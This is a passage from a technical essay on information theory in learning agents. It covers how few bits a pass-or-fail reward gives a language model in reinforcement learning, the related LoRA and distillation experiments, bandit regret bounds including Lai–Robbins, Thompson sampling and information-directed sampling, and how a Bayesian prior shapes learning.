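The main objection to these theories is that mutual information measures the bits that pass from input to output, but not the work of computing the output. Suppose an agent looks at chess positions. White can force a win in half of them, and the white king is on a light square in half of them. One policy reports whether White can force a win, and another reports the colour of the king's square. Each report carries 1 bit about the position, so the theories treat the two policies as equally demanding. Yet a child can report the colour, while no existing computer can solve every chess position. Mutual information can also overstate the difficulty of easy tasks. Copying a page of random digits transmits thousands of bits but requires almost no thought.

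This problem affects every penalty that depends only on mutual information. Relabeling the states does not change mutual information, as long as different states keep different labels. Encrypting everything the agent sees would therefore leave the penalty for each policy unchanged, even though an agent without the key would have to break the cipher to follow the same policy. A penalty that reflected this difficulty would need a measure of information that accounts for computation.

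Fox suggests that limits on information can serve as "a proxy for computational limitations". This is reasonable for an agent that looks up its actions in a table, because distinguishing fewer cases requires a smaller table. It also makes sense when moving information is the main limitation, as in a robot with a slow internal link. Tishby and Polani cite evidence that processing information is demanding for living organisms, and say that they want a general framework rather than an efficient algorithm. But for an agent that has to reason from an observation to an action, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

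The penalty on information also leaves out the computation needed to find the policy. A planner for an agent that sees the whole state and has no limit on information needs to calculate only the values of the actions. Fox notes that when information is penalized, the planner must also calculate how often each state occurs, because the best default probabilities depend on it. Planning for the limited agent can therefore take more computation than planning for the unlimited one.

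## How many bits a reward signal carries

Developers who train a language model on mathematics problems often give it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, an agent can learn no more from such a reward than the reward's entropy, which depends on how often the agent passes. If it passes with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

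| Pass rate | Surprise of a pass | Surprise of a failure | Average, h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bit | 0.47 bit |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bit | 0.08 bit |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.0014 bit | 0.011 bit |

An agent that passes one time in a thousand learns a lot from a pass but very little from each of the other 999 attempts, because it expected them to fail. An agent that always passes or always fails learns nothing from the reward.

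The reward may also carry less information than its entropy. If an examiner marks answers by tossing a coin, each mark has an entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about which answers are good.

### Guessing a password

Suppose an agent has to guess a password of 20 binary digits, and all 1,048,576 possibilities are equally likely. The result of the first try has an entropy of 0.00002 bit, because the agent is almost certain to fail. If it never repeats a guess, it needs about 524,000 tries on average. On average, its failures together supply 1.4 of the 20 bits, and the one success supplies the other 18.6.

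Other kinds of reply would make the task much easier:

| Reply after each try | Information from the first try | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.00002 bit | about 524,000 on average |
| Too high, too low or right | 1 bit | at most 21 |
| Number of correct digits | 3.2 bits | at most 21 |
| Which digits are correct | 20 bits | at most 2 |

The replies "too high" and "too low" are as short as "right" and "wrong", but they let the agent guess in the middle of the remaining range, where both replies are equally likely. If the agent is told how many digits are correct, it can change one digit at a time and see whether that count rises or falls.

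*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on a similar task, in which a model must memorise one value out of N. In theory, a model that sees the value needs the same number of episodes for any N, while one that is told only whether its guess was right needs a number proportional to N. The results agreed with this prediction.

### One bit per episode

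In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is usually one attempt at a problem, which may be thousands of tokens long. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of every token in a successful attempt and lower it for every token in a failed one. GRPO, a common version, has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a short proof that such a method learns on the order of 1 bit per episode. Let R be the unknown reward function, X the text the model writes, r the reward for that text, and G the resulting change to the model's weights. All quantities below take earlier training as given.

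1. The method calculates G from X and r, so the data processing inequality gives I(G; R) ≤ I(X, r; R).
2. The model writes X before it receives the reward, so X alone carries no new information about R. Therefore I(X, r; R) = I(r; R ∣ X).
3. The reward cannot carry more information than its own entropy, so I(r; R ∣ X) ≤ H(r). For a pass-or-fail reward, this is at most 1 bit.

The length of the text does not appear in the result. G may contain billions of numbers, but the method calculates all of them from the model's own text and a single reward.

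Repeated attempts at the same problem can supply less than 1 bit each. *sft v rl* (2025) shows that if only one final answer is correct, K attempts carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits about it. The attempts contain at most K different answers, and either one of these is correct or none is, so there are at most K + 1 possible patterns of rewards. For 32 attempts, the limit is about 5 bits in total.

Supervised training gives a model something to learn at every token, because the model predicts each token of an existing text and then sees the real one. The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits for a model that knows how common each token is, and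 Ord estimates about 3 bits for a well-trained model that also uses the preceding text. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which then provides less than 0.0001 bit per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an episode may contain a million tokens. Supervised text would then provide roughly a million times as much information per token.

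In *bits per sample*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel adds that a low pass rate makes the difference even larger. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.001% as the next word after "The sky is", seeing the correct word supplies 16.6 bits, while learning only that its guess of "halcyon" is wrong supplies almost nothing. Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so a model trained from scratch would spend most of its training at pass rates where rewards carry almost no information. This would explain why reinforcement learning works best on a model that already succeeds fairly often, and why making the problems harder as the model improves helps. Self-play against an equal opponent also keeps the pass rate near 50%.

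Patel compares −log₂ p for supervised learning with h(p) for reinforcement learning, which makes the reward look more informative than the correct answer when the pass rate is above 50%. This is impossible, because anyone who sees the correct answer can work out whether a guess was right. The error comes from comparing the surprise of one particular answer with an average over passes and failures. If the first formula is also averaged over all possible answers, the correct answer is always at least as informative as the reward. The mistake does not affect Patel's argument about low pass rates.

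### How small an update can be

If rewards carry so few bits, a small change to the model should be able to store what it learns from them. For each weight matrix, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to them. Their width is the rank, and a rank of 1 gives the smallest update.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update for this model has 3 million parameters, and earlier research had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. On these problems and on a set of school mathematics problems, rank-1 training did as well as training all the weights. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank updates fell behind full training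 as they ran out of capacity. These results fit the theory but are only a loose test of the 1-bit figure, because the rank-1 update could store almost 20 times as much information as the rewards could supply.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested much smaller updates. Their method trains a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes throughout the network. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems, going through the set three times with four attempts at each problem:

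| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The training used 90,000 rewards, but the 13 numbers could store at most 208 bits of what those rewards supplied. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge it needed, and that the update changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They attribute the weaker results of supervised training to the need to imitate every token of an example, including details that do not affect whether the answer is correct.

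The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model a score of 88.2% on the same problems, which would make the gain less than four points. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%, but this figure and the 40.3% for the untrained model come from another group's paper. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen models had seen similar problems before this training began.

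### What a denser signal gains

A teacher model can supply information at every token. In the method that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the student model writes a solution and the teacher grades each token x with

log₂ [T(x) / S(x)],

where T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the grade is −3.3. The grades can therefore show the student where a solution went wrong, although they do not check the final answer. In the company's example, the words that began a mistaken line of reasoning got low grades, but the wrong answer did not, because it followed predictably from that reasoning.

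Thinking Machines Lab compared the methods directly by training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, then using it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and the copy reached the same performance in fewer than 10. Distillation could also use shorter texts and smaller batches, so it needed 50 to 100 times less computation in total, not counting the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher. The saving is far smaller than a count of bits might suggest. An episode can contain thousands of tokens, but many are easy to predict, so their grades carry little information.

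The Qwen3 Technical Report includes a similar comparison. The starting model scored 55.0% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation again requires that a good teacher already exists.

If denser rewards put more information into a model, they might also require a larger update to store it. Mark Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford, tested this with 54 training runs on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model scored 37.5% before training, and its average scores afterwards were:

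| Reward | Rank-1 update | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Once per solution, for a correct answer | 55% | 55% |
| Once per reasoning step, from a separate grading model | 47% | 48% |
| At every token, from a teacher | 43% | 42% |

The scores for step-by-step rewards are the highest the model reached before training collapsed. The model learned to write more and more steps, until it stopped giving answers and its score fell to zero.

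The theory limits how much information a reward can supply, not how much a model will absorb in a run of only 100 steps, so Gernitis's conclusion that its prediction about update size is false is too strong. With just 100 test problems, the experiment also could not detect differences of less than about five percentage points. Its results do show that a denser reward is not always better. The pass-or-fail reward led to the best scores, even though it could supply at most 1,600 bits over the 1,600 episodes in each run. The teacher's grades rewarded resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness.

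Other work has found similar problems with dense signals. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises a paper in which token-by-token grades proved brittle on long tasks. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that when a model serves as its own teacher, a large difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities may reflect only a difference in style.

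### What the bound limits

The bound limits how much information about the reward function reaches the model's weights, not how much the model's performance improves. Suppose a model has learned 1,024 methods for a type of problem, only one of which works, and picks one at random each time. It needs only 10 bits to identify the method that works, and its pass rate then rises from 0.1% to 100%. It may need hundreds of attempts to get those 10 bits. They only identify which of the learned methods works, so they would be useless to a model that had never learned that method.

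*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts that rewards supply few bits, but argues that all of them concern success at the task. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern which word comes next, and training on them can drown out the bits that matter for the task. The essay says that reinforcement learning often produces large gains in as few as ten steps, and that training a model on its own successful solutions as ordinary text works less well, although it supplies far more bits. It gives no data for either claim and describes itself as speculative. It agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning can make only changes that require few bits, and could not teach a model language from scratch.

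Ord hypothesizes that the shortage of bits affects the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. For example, reinforcement learning produced a program that played Go better than any human but could not play tic-tac-toe. He acknowledges that arguments based on bits may matter less than they first appear to.

A model can improve even when the rewards carry no information. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues discuss a report that GRPO improved some Qwen models at mathematics with random rewards. Every policy has the same expected reward when rewards are random, so the expected policy gradient is zero, and any improvement must come from the model and the training procedure. In experiments with Qwen models, including those with 13 trained parameters, a rise in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learned from the rewards.

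The bound also leaves out information that a model produces by reasoning. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) counts the bits still missing from a partly written solution as −log₂ p, where p is its probability of succeeding. A token that raises p from 1/8 to 1/2 supplies 2 of the 3 missing bits. Averaged over many episodes, a policy gradient gives each token credit for the rise in p, here 3/8. Rewards that arrive only at the end can therefore still strengthen useful steps in the middle.

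Richer feedback can raise the limit. A reward for partial success, such as the number of correct digits in a password, has more than two possible values. Ord notes that a reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

If an episode also contains observations from outside the model, the second step of the proof no longer holds. For example, an error message that names the faulty line of a program can carry much more than 1 bit. An ordinary policy gradient makes little use of this information, because it only makes the model's own tokens more or less probable. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a method that also learns to predict observations might extract more information from each episode.

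Written criticism can also speed up training. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), an agent that received critiques of its earlier failures needed fewer than half as many training steps. The paper attributes this to an increase in mutual information between what the agent sees and the best action, but it assumes that increase without measuring it.

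## How quickly an agent can learn to act well

An agent can gain no more information from a reward than the reward's entropy. An agent that learns by acting also chooses which rewards it sees, and it may have to accept a low reward now to find out about a better option. Regret is the reward it loses, compared with the best policy, because it had to learn.

### The bandit problem

In the simplest case, an agent chooses repeatedly among the same options, and each option gives rewards with fixed probabilities the agent doesn't know. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after an old name for slot machines. The agent's choices don't change the world, so the only reason to pick an option that looks worse is to learn about it.

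Suppose an online shop can suggest a familiar product, which half of all customers buy, or a new one. The shop thinks there is a 20% chance that three quarters of customers would buy the new product, and an 80% chance that only a quarter would. The new product's expected success rate is therefore 0.35, so a shop that acts only on its present belief suggests the familiar one. It learns nothing about the new product by doing so, and makes the same choice every time. Over 10,000 customers, its expected regret is 0.2 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 500 sales. If it instead suggested the new product to the first 50 customers and then kept whichever product sold better, its expected regret would be about 10 sales.

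It doesn't help to value each trial by how much it would improve the next decision. After one sale of the new product, its expected success rate rises to only 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so a single trial never changes the shop's choice. For the same reason, the first listen was worthless to an agent that could walk away from the tiger. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) uses a problem of this kind to show that the knowledge gradient algorithm, which values trials this way, can stay with the wrong option for ever.

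The Bayes-optimal policy would strike the right balance, but Russo and Van Roy note that it is generally infeasible to compute or even store. Researchers therefore look for simpler rules and for lower bounds on regret to compare them with.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) studies how an agent should divide its trials among several options in the long run. Its lower bound applies only to policies that learn to act well in every problem of a given kind. This excludes a policy that always picks the same option and happens to be right.

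Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Over a large number of steps T, the agent must try the worse option at least about

ln T / D(worse ‖ better)

times, where D is the KL divergence between their payoffs, in nats. Here

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204,

and ln 10,000 is 9.21, so the formula gives about 450 trials of the worse option in 10,000 steps. Each of them loses 0.1 on average, for a regret of 45.

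*Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) derives the bound in a few lines. In outline, the argument compares the real world with an imaginary one:

1. In the imaginary world, the better option still succeeds with probability 0.6, but the other now succeeds slightly more often than that, say with probability 0.601. A good policy must choose this other option rarely in the real world and almost always in the imaginary one.
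2. Trials of the 0.6 option look the same in both worlds. Only trials of the other option help to tell the worlds apart, and each adds about 0.021 nat to the KL divergence between the histories that the agent would see in them.
3. Consider the event that the agent chooses the other option in less than half of its steps. Its probability is close to 1 in the real world and, for a good policy, not much more than 1/T in the imaginary one. The KL divergence between these two probabilities is about ln T.
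4. The agent's history determines whether the event happened. A version of the data processing inequality holds for KL divergence, so the histories must differ by at least ln T nats as well. That takes about ln T / 0.021 trials, and the figure approaches ln T / 0.0204 as 0.601 is moved down towards 0.6.

If the better option succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%, the agent needs only about 18 trials of the worse one. If the two success rates are 0.60 and 0.59, the formula gives more than 44,000 trials in 10,000 steps, which is impossible. The bound holds only as the number of steps approaches infinity, and 10,000 steps are far too few for two options this similar. The agent also loses little in that case, since its regret cannot exceed 100 even if it always picks the worse option.

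The bound also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) study an agent with two options that knows the mean reward of the better one and the gap Δ between them, but not which option is better. Its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, no matter how many steps it takes. The proof above fails here because the agent can rule out the imaginary world, where the best success rate is 0.601. With a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 160, and the Lai–Robbins formula reaches that value only after about 10¹⁴ steps. The result is therefore more useful for showing the effect of prior knowledge than for reducing regret in practice.

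### Bounds for Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which states the agent will meet next. Suppose the agent always sees the state and there are S states, A actions and K episodes of L steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The rules may differ from one step of an episode to the next. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a lower bound on worst-case regret, which leaving out constant factors is

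min{√(SAL³K), LK}.

It also presents a learning method that matches this bound for every K, up to logarithmic factors.

LK is the most reward an agent could lose. In the other term, the factor SAL is the number of separate rules the agent has to learn, one for each combination of state, action and step. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and L, so its variance can be of order L², which accounts for the other two powers of L. Regret grows with the square root of K because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

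*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces two powers of L to variance, but attributes the third to a union bound, a way of ensuring that many estimates are right at once. A union bound normally adds only a logarithmic factor, so the number of separate rules is a better explanation. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) supports this by showing that when the rules are the same at every step, the optimal regret is of order √(SAL²K), which has one fewer power of L under the square root.

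For example, a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps has 1,000 rules. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal after 1,000 episodes, or one for each rule. Until then, an agent in the worst case may lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. After 100,000 episodes, the bound on lost reward is 100,000, a tenth of the possible total. The guarantee for the 2017 method, applied to rules that vary from step to step, includes an extra term of L³S²A, so it reaches the optimal rate only after about 40 million episodes. The 2023 method removed this delay.

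*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the lower bound by building a family of two-state decision processes from a bandit problem whose worst-case regret grows as √T. This is consistent with the logarithmic regret of Lai and Robbins, who keep the problem fixed while time increases. A worst-case bound fixes the time T first and then takes the hardest problem for that time, in which the options differ by slightly too little for the agent to tell them apart.

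### Thompson sampling and the information ratio

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible world at random from its belief and takes the action that would be best in that world. If it believes with probability 0.7 that the first of two options is better, it chooses the first option 70% of the time. William Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. It received little academic attention until experiments around 2010 showed that it outperformed the leading methods, and Microsoft, Google Analytics and LinkedIn have since used it.

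Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) prove in *Thompson Sampling* that the rule attains the Lai–Robbins rate when each trial is a success or a failure. *Thompson sampling* (2026) calculates how often the rule picks each option. Suppose rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the worse option is worse by Δ, and the agent has tried it n times and knows the better option well. The chance that the agent picks the worse option on the next trial is about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds Δ√n. For Δ = 0.1, this is 16% after 100 trials of the worse option and 0.08% after 1,000. The chance falls roughly as exp(−nΔ²/2), so it reaches 1/T after about 2 ln T/Δ² of these trials. This is the Lai–Robbins figure, because the KL divergence between the two options is Δ²/2.

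These results say little about options that are related to one another, or about an agent that already knows something useful. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, cover both with a quantity they call the information ratio:

Γₜ = (expected regret at step t)² / (information gained at step t about which action is best).

The expectation and the information both use the agent's belief at that moment. A small ratio means that the agent loses much reward only when it expects to learn much about the best action, A\*. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the total expected regret over T steps is at most

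√(Γ · H(A\*) · T),

where H(A\*) is the entropy of the best action under the agent's prior. The proof is short:

1. Let Iₜ be the information gained at step t. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret at that step is √(Γₜ Iₜ), which is at most √(Γ Iₜ).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √Iₜ over T steps is at most √T times the square root of the sum of Iₜ.
3. By the chain rule, the expected sum of Iₜ is the information that the whole history contains about A\*. This cannot exceed H(A\*), because the agent cannot learn more about the best action than it was missing.

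To use the theorem, we need an upper bound on Γ. For Thompson sampling with N options and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most N/2 when information is measured in nats. Let α(a) be the agent's probability that option a is best, and d(a, b) the change in the expected reward of a if the agent learned that b was best.

1. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is best, so the expected regret is Σ α(a) d(a, a), with the sum over all options.
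2. The information gained is the sum of α(a) α(b) D(a, b) over all pairs, where D(a, b) is the KL divergence between what the agent would expect to see from a if it knew that b was best and what it expects now. By Pinsker's inequality, D(a, b) is at least 2 d(a, b)².
3. Leaving out the pairs in which a and b differ can only reduce the sum. The information is therefore at least 2 Σ α(a)² d(a, a)².
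4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the regret is at most N Σ α(a)² d(a, a)², which is at most N/2 times the information.

With ten options that are equally likely to be best, the entropy H(A\*) is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Over 10,000 steps, the regret of Thompson sampling is therefore at most √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339. If the agent starts out 90% sure which option is best and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine, the entropy is 0.54 nat and the bound falls to 165.

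The ratio is smaller when a trial of one option also gives information about others. Russo and Van Roy show that if every expected reward is a weighted sum of d unknown numbers, with known weights, Γ is at most d/2. If each trial reveals what every option would have paid, Γ is at most 1/2. Over 10,000 steps, with all options equally likely to be best, the bounds are:

| What one trial reveals | 10 options | 1,000 options |
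|---|---|---|
| The reward of that option only | 339 | 5,877 |
| A weighted sum of 3 unknown numbers | 186 | 322 |
| The rewards of all options | 107 | 186 |

The true regret may be much lower than these figures. Russo and Van Roy cite a result that for some priors no policy can have an expected regret below √(NT)/20, which is about 16 for ten options and 10,000 steps. That is about a twentieth of the upper bound of 339, so the bounds show how regret grows with N and T much more precisely than they show its size.

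*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) uses the same argument to bound the sum of squared regrets over all future steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is N/2 times the entropy. With ten equally likely options, the sum is at most 11.5, so the agent's expected regret is 0.1 or more on at most about 1,150 steps, however long it runs.

### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling never chooses an action that the agent knows cannot be the best, even if that action would provide a lot of information. In an example by Russo and Van Roy, one of K actions, number θ, gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An additional action, number 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ). This is at most 1/2, so action 0 cannot be the best, but its reward reveals θ.

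With K = 100, Thompson sampling tries the ordinary options one at a time and makes about 50 mistakes on average before it finds the good one. An agent that chose option 0 once would lose less than 1 in total. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which choose the option with the highest plausible reward, have the same weakness.

Information-directed sampling corrects this by minimising the information ratio directly. At each step, the agent calculates each action's expected regret and expected information about A\*. It then chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise the squared expected regret divided by the expected information. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomise among more than two actions. In the example, the ratio is 17.5 for Thompson sampling on its first step and 0.21 for option 0, so information-directed sampling chooses option 0.

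In another of their examples, one of 1,024 components produces all the reward. The agent can test any set of components together, but the reward is then divided by the size of the set. Thompson sampling tests components one at a time and may need as many as 1,024 steps. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining candidates at each step and finds the right one in 10 steps.

Information-directed sampling never has a higher ratio than Thompson sampling under the same belief, so every bound proved through Thompson sampling's ratio applies to it too. A lower ratio does not guarantee lower regret in every problem, because the rule accounts only for the next observation. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, however, information-directed sampling also did better on standard bandit problems, in which no action is especially revealing. Its main disadvantage is that the information from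 each action can be difficult to calculate.

*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the method to problems where the best action depends on a context that changes from round to round. The agent therefore has to learn a rule that gives the best action for each context. By the data processing inequality, the agent cannot learn more about the best action in the current context than it learns about the rule, and this limits the total information it gains over all rounds.

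*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) treats rewards with M components. It bounds the information ratio of Thompson sampling by 32NM when each component lies between 0 and 1. For a single component, this is 64 times Russo and Van Roy's N/2, so the bound on regret is eight times as high. The result is useful mainly for showing that the ratio grows at most linearly with M.

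### Choosing what to learn

Both methods can avoid learning everything about a world because they need only enough information to act. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu and colleagues point out that the entropy of a complex environment is typically enormous or infinite. Even a single success rate is a real number and would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly. With a uniform prior, 10,000 trials of an option provide only about 6 bits about its success rate. A robot that might have to work in any physical surroundings faces a vast number of such unknowns, and it could not store all the answers even if it had time to gather them.

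An agent that seeks information for its own sake may therefore never get round to earning reward. Lu and colleagues mention a study in which irrelevant but complex patterns on a television screen drew a curious agent's attention and badly slowed its learning. Russo and Van Roy describe a milder case, in which a shop can show a customer any selection from 20 products and the customer picks a favourite. The shop knows without learning anything that it is best to show all 20. The customer's full order of preference contains 61 bits of information, and an agent that values those bits too highly will hide the favourite product to find out which comes second.

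Lu and colleagues propose that the designer choose a learning target, χ, which says what the agent should try to find out. The target should require few bits, and an agent that knew it should be able to act well. Their bound has a term for each requirement. If the information ratio, with regret measured against a policy that already knows the target, is at most Γ, then

regret ≤ √(Γ · I(χ; environment) · T) + regret of the policy that knows χ.

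One possible target is the first option on a list to have an expected reward within ε of the best. Suppose a shop has a million products and its prior for each success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. Identifying the best product takes 19.9 bits, and Thompson sampling's bound of √(N · H(A\*) · T/2) on lost sales is about 263,000 for 10,000 customers. This bound is useless because the shop can lose at most 10,000 sales. If the shop settles for any product within 0.1 of the best, at least one in ten qualifies, and identifying the target takes at most 4.8 bits. The bound by Lu and colleagues is then about 3,600, however many products there are. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) develops this approach for agents that value early rewards more than later ones.

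Choosing a target that takes less information to learn doesn't always help. If one product in a million sells and the others never do, no other product is nearly as good, so the agent still has to search for the one that sells.

Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, use a "blurry" version of the unknown world as the target in their proof, without changing Thompson sampling itself. If rewards are weighted sums of three unknown numbers, their bound on regret is about 670 over 10,000 steps, even with infinitely many options.

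Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy let rate-distortion theory choose the target. Among all targets that lose at most ε per step on average, they look for the one that takes the fewest bits. If that number is R(ε), the bound has the form

√(Γ · R(ε) · T) + εT.

As in the parcel-sorting example, accepting a small loss reduces the number of bits the agent needs. A rough target suits a short task, but over a long one εT becomes the larger term, so a more exact target is worth the extra bits.

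These bounds are hardest to apply when actions have delayed effects. Lu and colleagues extend the information ratio to information that arrives several steps after an action, and their general theorem covers any agent whose uncertainty about its target never increases. But getting a figure from the theorem still requires a bound on the ratio. For Thompson sampling on a simple class of Markov decision processes, their calculation relies on a conjecture they do not prove.

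### Guarantees without a prior

Foster and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, replace the prior with a list of possible models of the world. They assume that the true model is on the list but not that any model is more probable than another. Their decision-estimation coefficient measures how hard it is to act well and find the true model at the same time. Let M̂ be the agent's current estimate, let g(π, M) be the regret of decision π if model M is true, and let p be the probabilities with which the agent chooses its decisions. The coefficient is

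min over p, max over M, of E[g(π, M) − γ h²(M(π), M̂(π))].

M(π) is the distribution of what the agent would observe after decision π, and h² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily one can use data to tell two distributions apart. The agent prepares for the model under which its choice would be worst. But a model gets less weight if its predicted observations are very different from those of M̂, because the agent would need only a few observations to find out which of the two was wrong. γ controls how strongly this difference reduces the model's weight.

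Foster and colleagues turn the definition into a method, Estimation-to-Decisions. In each round the agent updates its estimate by ordinary supervised learning and then chooses the probabilities p that achieve the minimum. Up to constants, its regret is at most

T · (coefficient) + γ · (estimation error),

and for a finite list the estimation error is at most the logarithm of the number of models. In a bandit problem with N options, the coefficient is roughly N/γ. The best choice of γ then gives a regret of order √(N · ln(number of models) · T), which has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's bound with the logarithm in place of the entropy.

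The approach also gives a lower bound that applies to every method. Foster and colleagues therefore describe the coefficient as necessary and sufficient for efficient learning, although the upper and lower bounds do not match exactly. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves the lower bound, but leaves open whether the estimation error has to appear in the upper bound. For finite Markov decision processes, the general method's bound is also weaker than the specialised bound given earlier.

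One can also relax the goal here when there are many actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the coefficient for an agent judged against the best of the policies that spread their choices over many actions, instead of against the single best action. This serves much the same purpose as a satisfactory learning target, but doesn't require a prior on how common good actions are.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee covers every model on the list, while Russo and Van Roy's is an average over the prior. Regret could therefore be much larger than Russo and Van Roy's figure of 339 in worlds that the agent considers improbable. If a set of worlds has prior probability q, the average regret within it is at most 339/q. No agent can lose more than 10,000 over 10,000 steps, so the average bound guarantees nothing about worlds whose total probability is below 3.4%. An agent whose prior is badly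 wrong may be in one of those worlds. In all these problems, an agent can also follow a bad choice with a better one at the next step or in the next episode, which is not possible in every environment.

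## What a prior can stop a Bayesian agent from learning

In the discussion under *The Bayesian Agent*, a reader described three bowls of jellybeans. Someone draws three beans from each bowl, and all of them are red. The probability that the next bean is also red depends on what the agent assumes about the bowl:

| What the agent assumes | Probability that the next bean is red |
|---|---|
| The bowl started with ten red beans and ten white ones | 7/17, or 0.41 |
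| A monkey threw in the beans, each red or white with probability 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Any proportion of red beans was equally probable at the start | 4/5 |

The same three beans lower the first agent's probability, leave the second agent's unchanged and raise the third agent's. The reader concluded that a bad prior can make an agent learn in the wrong direction. royf replied with the example of the recording studios, where three people with different priors see the same red light and all update correctly.

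This justifies the agents' reasoning, but it does not make their beliefs equally good. Suppose the bowl started with ten beans of each colour. The third agent updated correctly from its prior, but the update made its forecast worse. It now expects red with probability 0.8, which gives an average logarithmic loss of 1.50 bits on the next bean. If it had ignored the three beans and stayed at 0.5, its loss would have been 1 bit.

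An agent that does not know which assumption is right can include all three in its prior. If it gives each a probability of 1/3, then after the three red beans these probabilities become 0.22, 0.26 and 0.52, and it expects the next bean to be red with probability 0.64. It will learn from further draws which assumption predicts best. This kind of uncertainty can worsen its predictions only by a limited amount.

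### The guarantee for prediction

Suppose an agent has a list of hypotheses and gives hypothesis h a prior probability of Pr(h). It predicts a sequence of observations x one at a time and updates by Bayes' theorem after each. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives the agent's guarantee from a property called dominance:

1. The agent's probability for the whole sequence is Q(x) = Σ Pr(h) Pr(x ∣ h), with the sum over all hypotheses.
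2. No term in the sum is negative, so Q(x) ≥ Pr(h) Pr(x ∣ h) for each single h.
3. The agent's surprises at the separate observations add up to −log₂ Q(x). Taking logarithms in step 2 gives −log₂ Q(x) ≤ −log₂ Pr(x ∣ h) + log₂ [1/Pr(h)].

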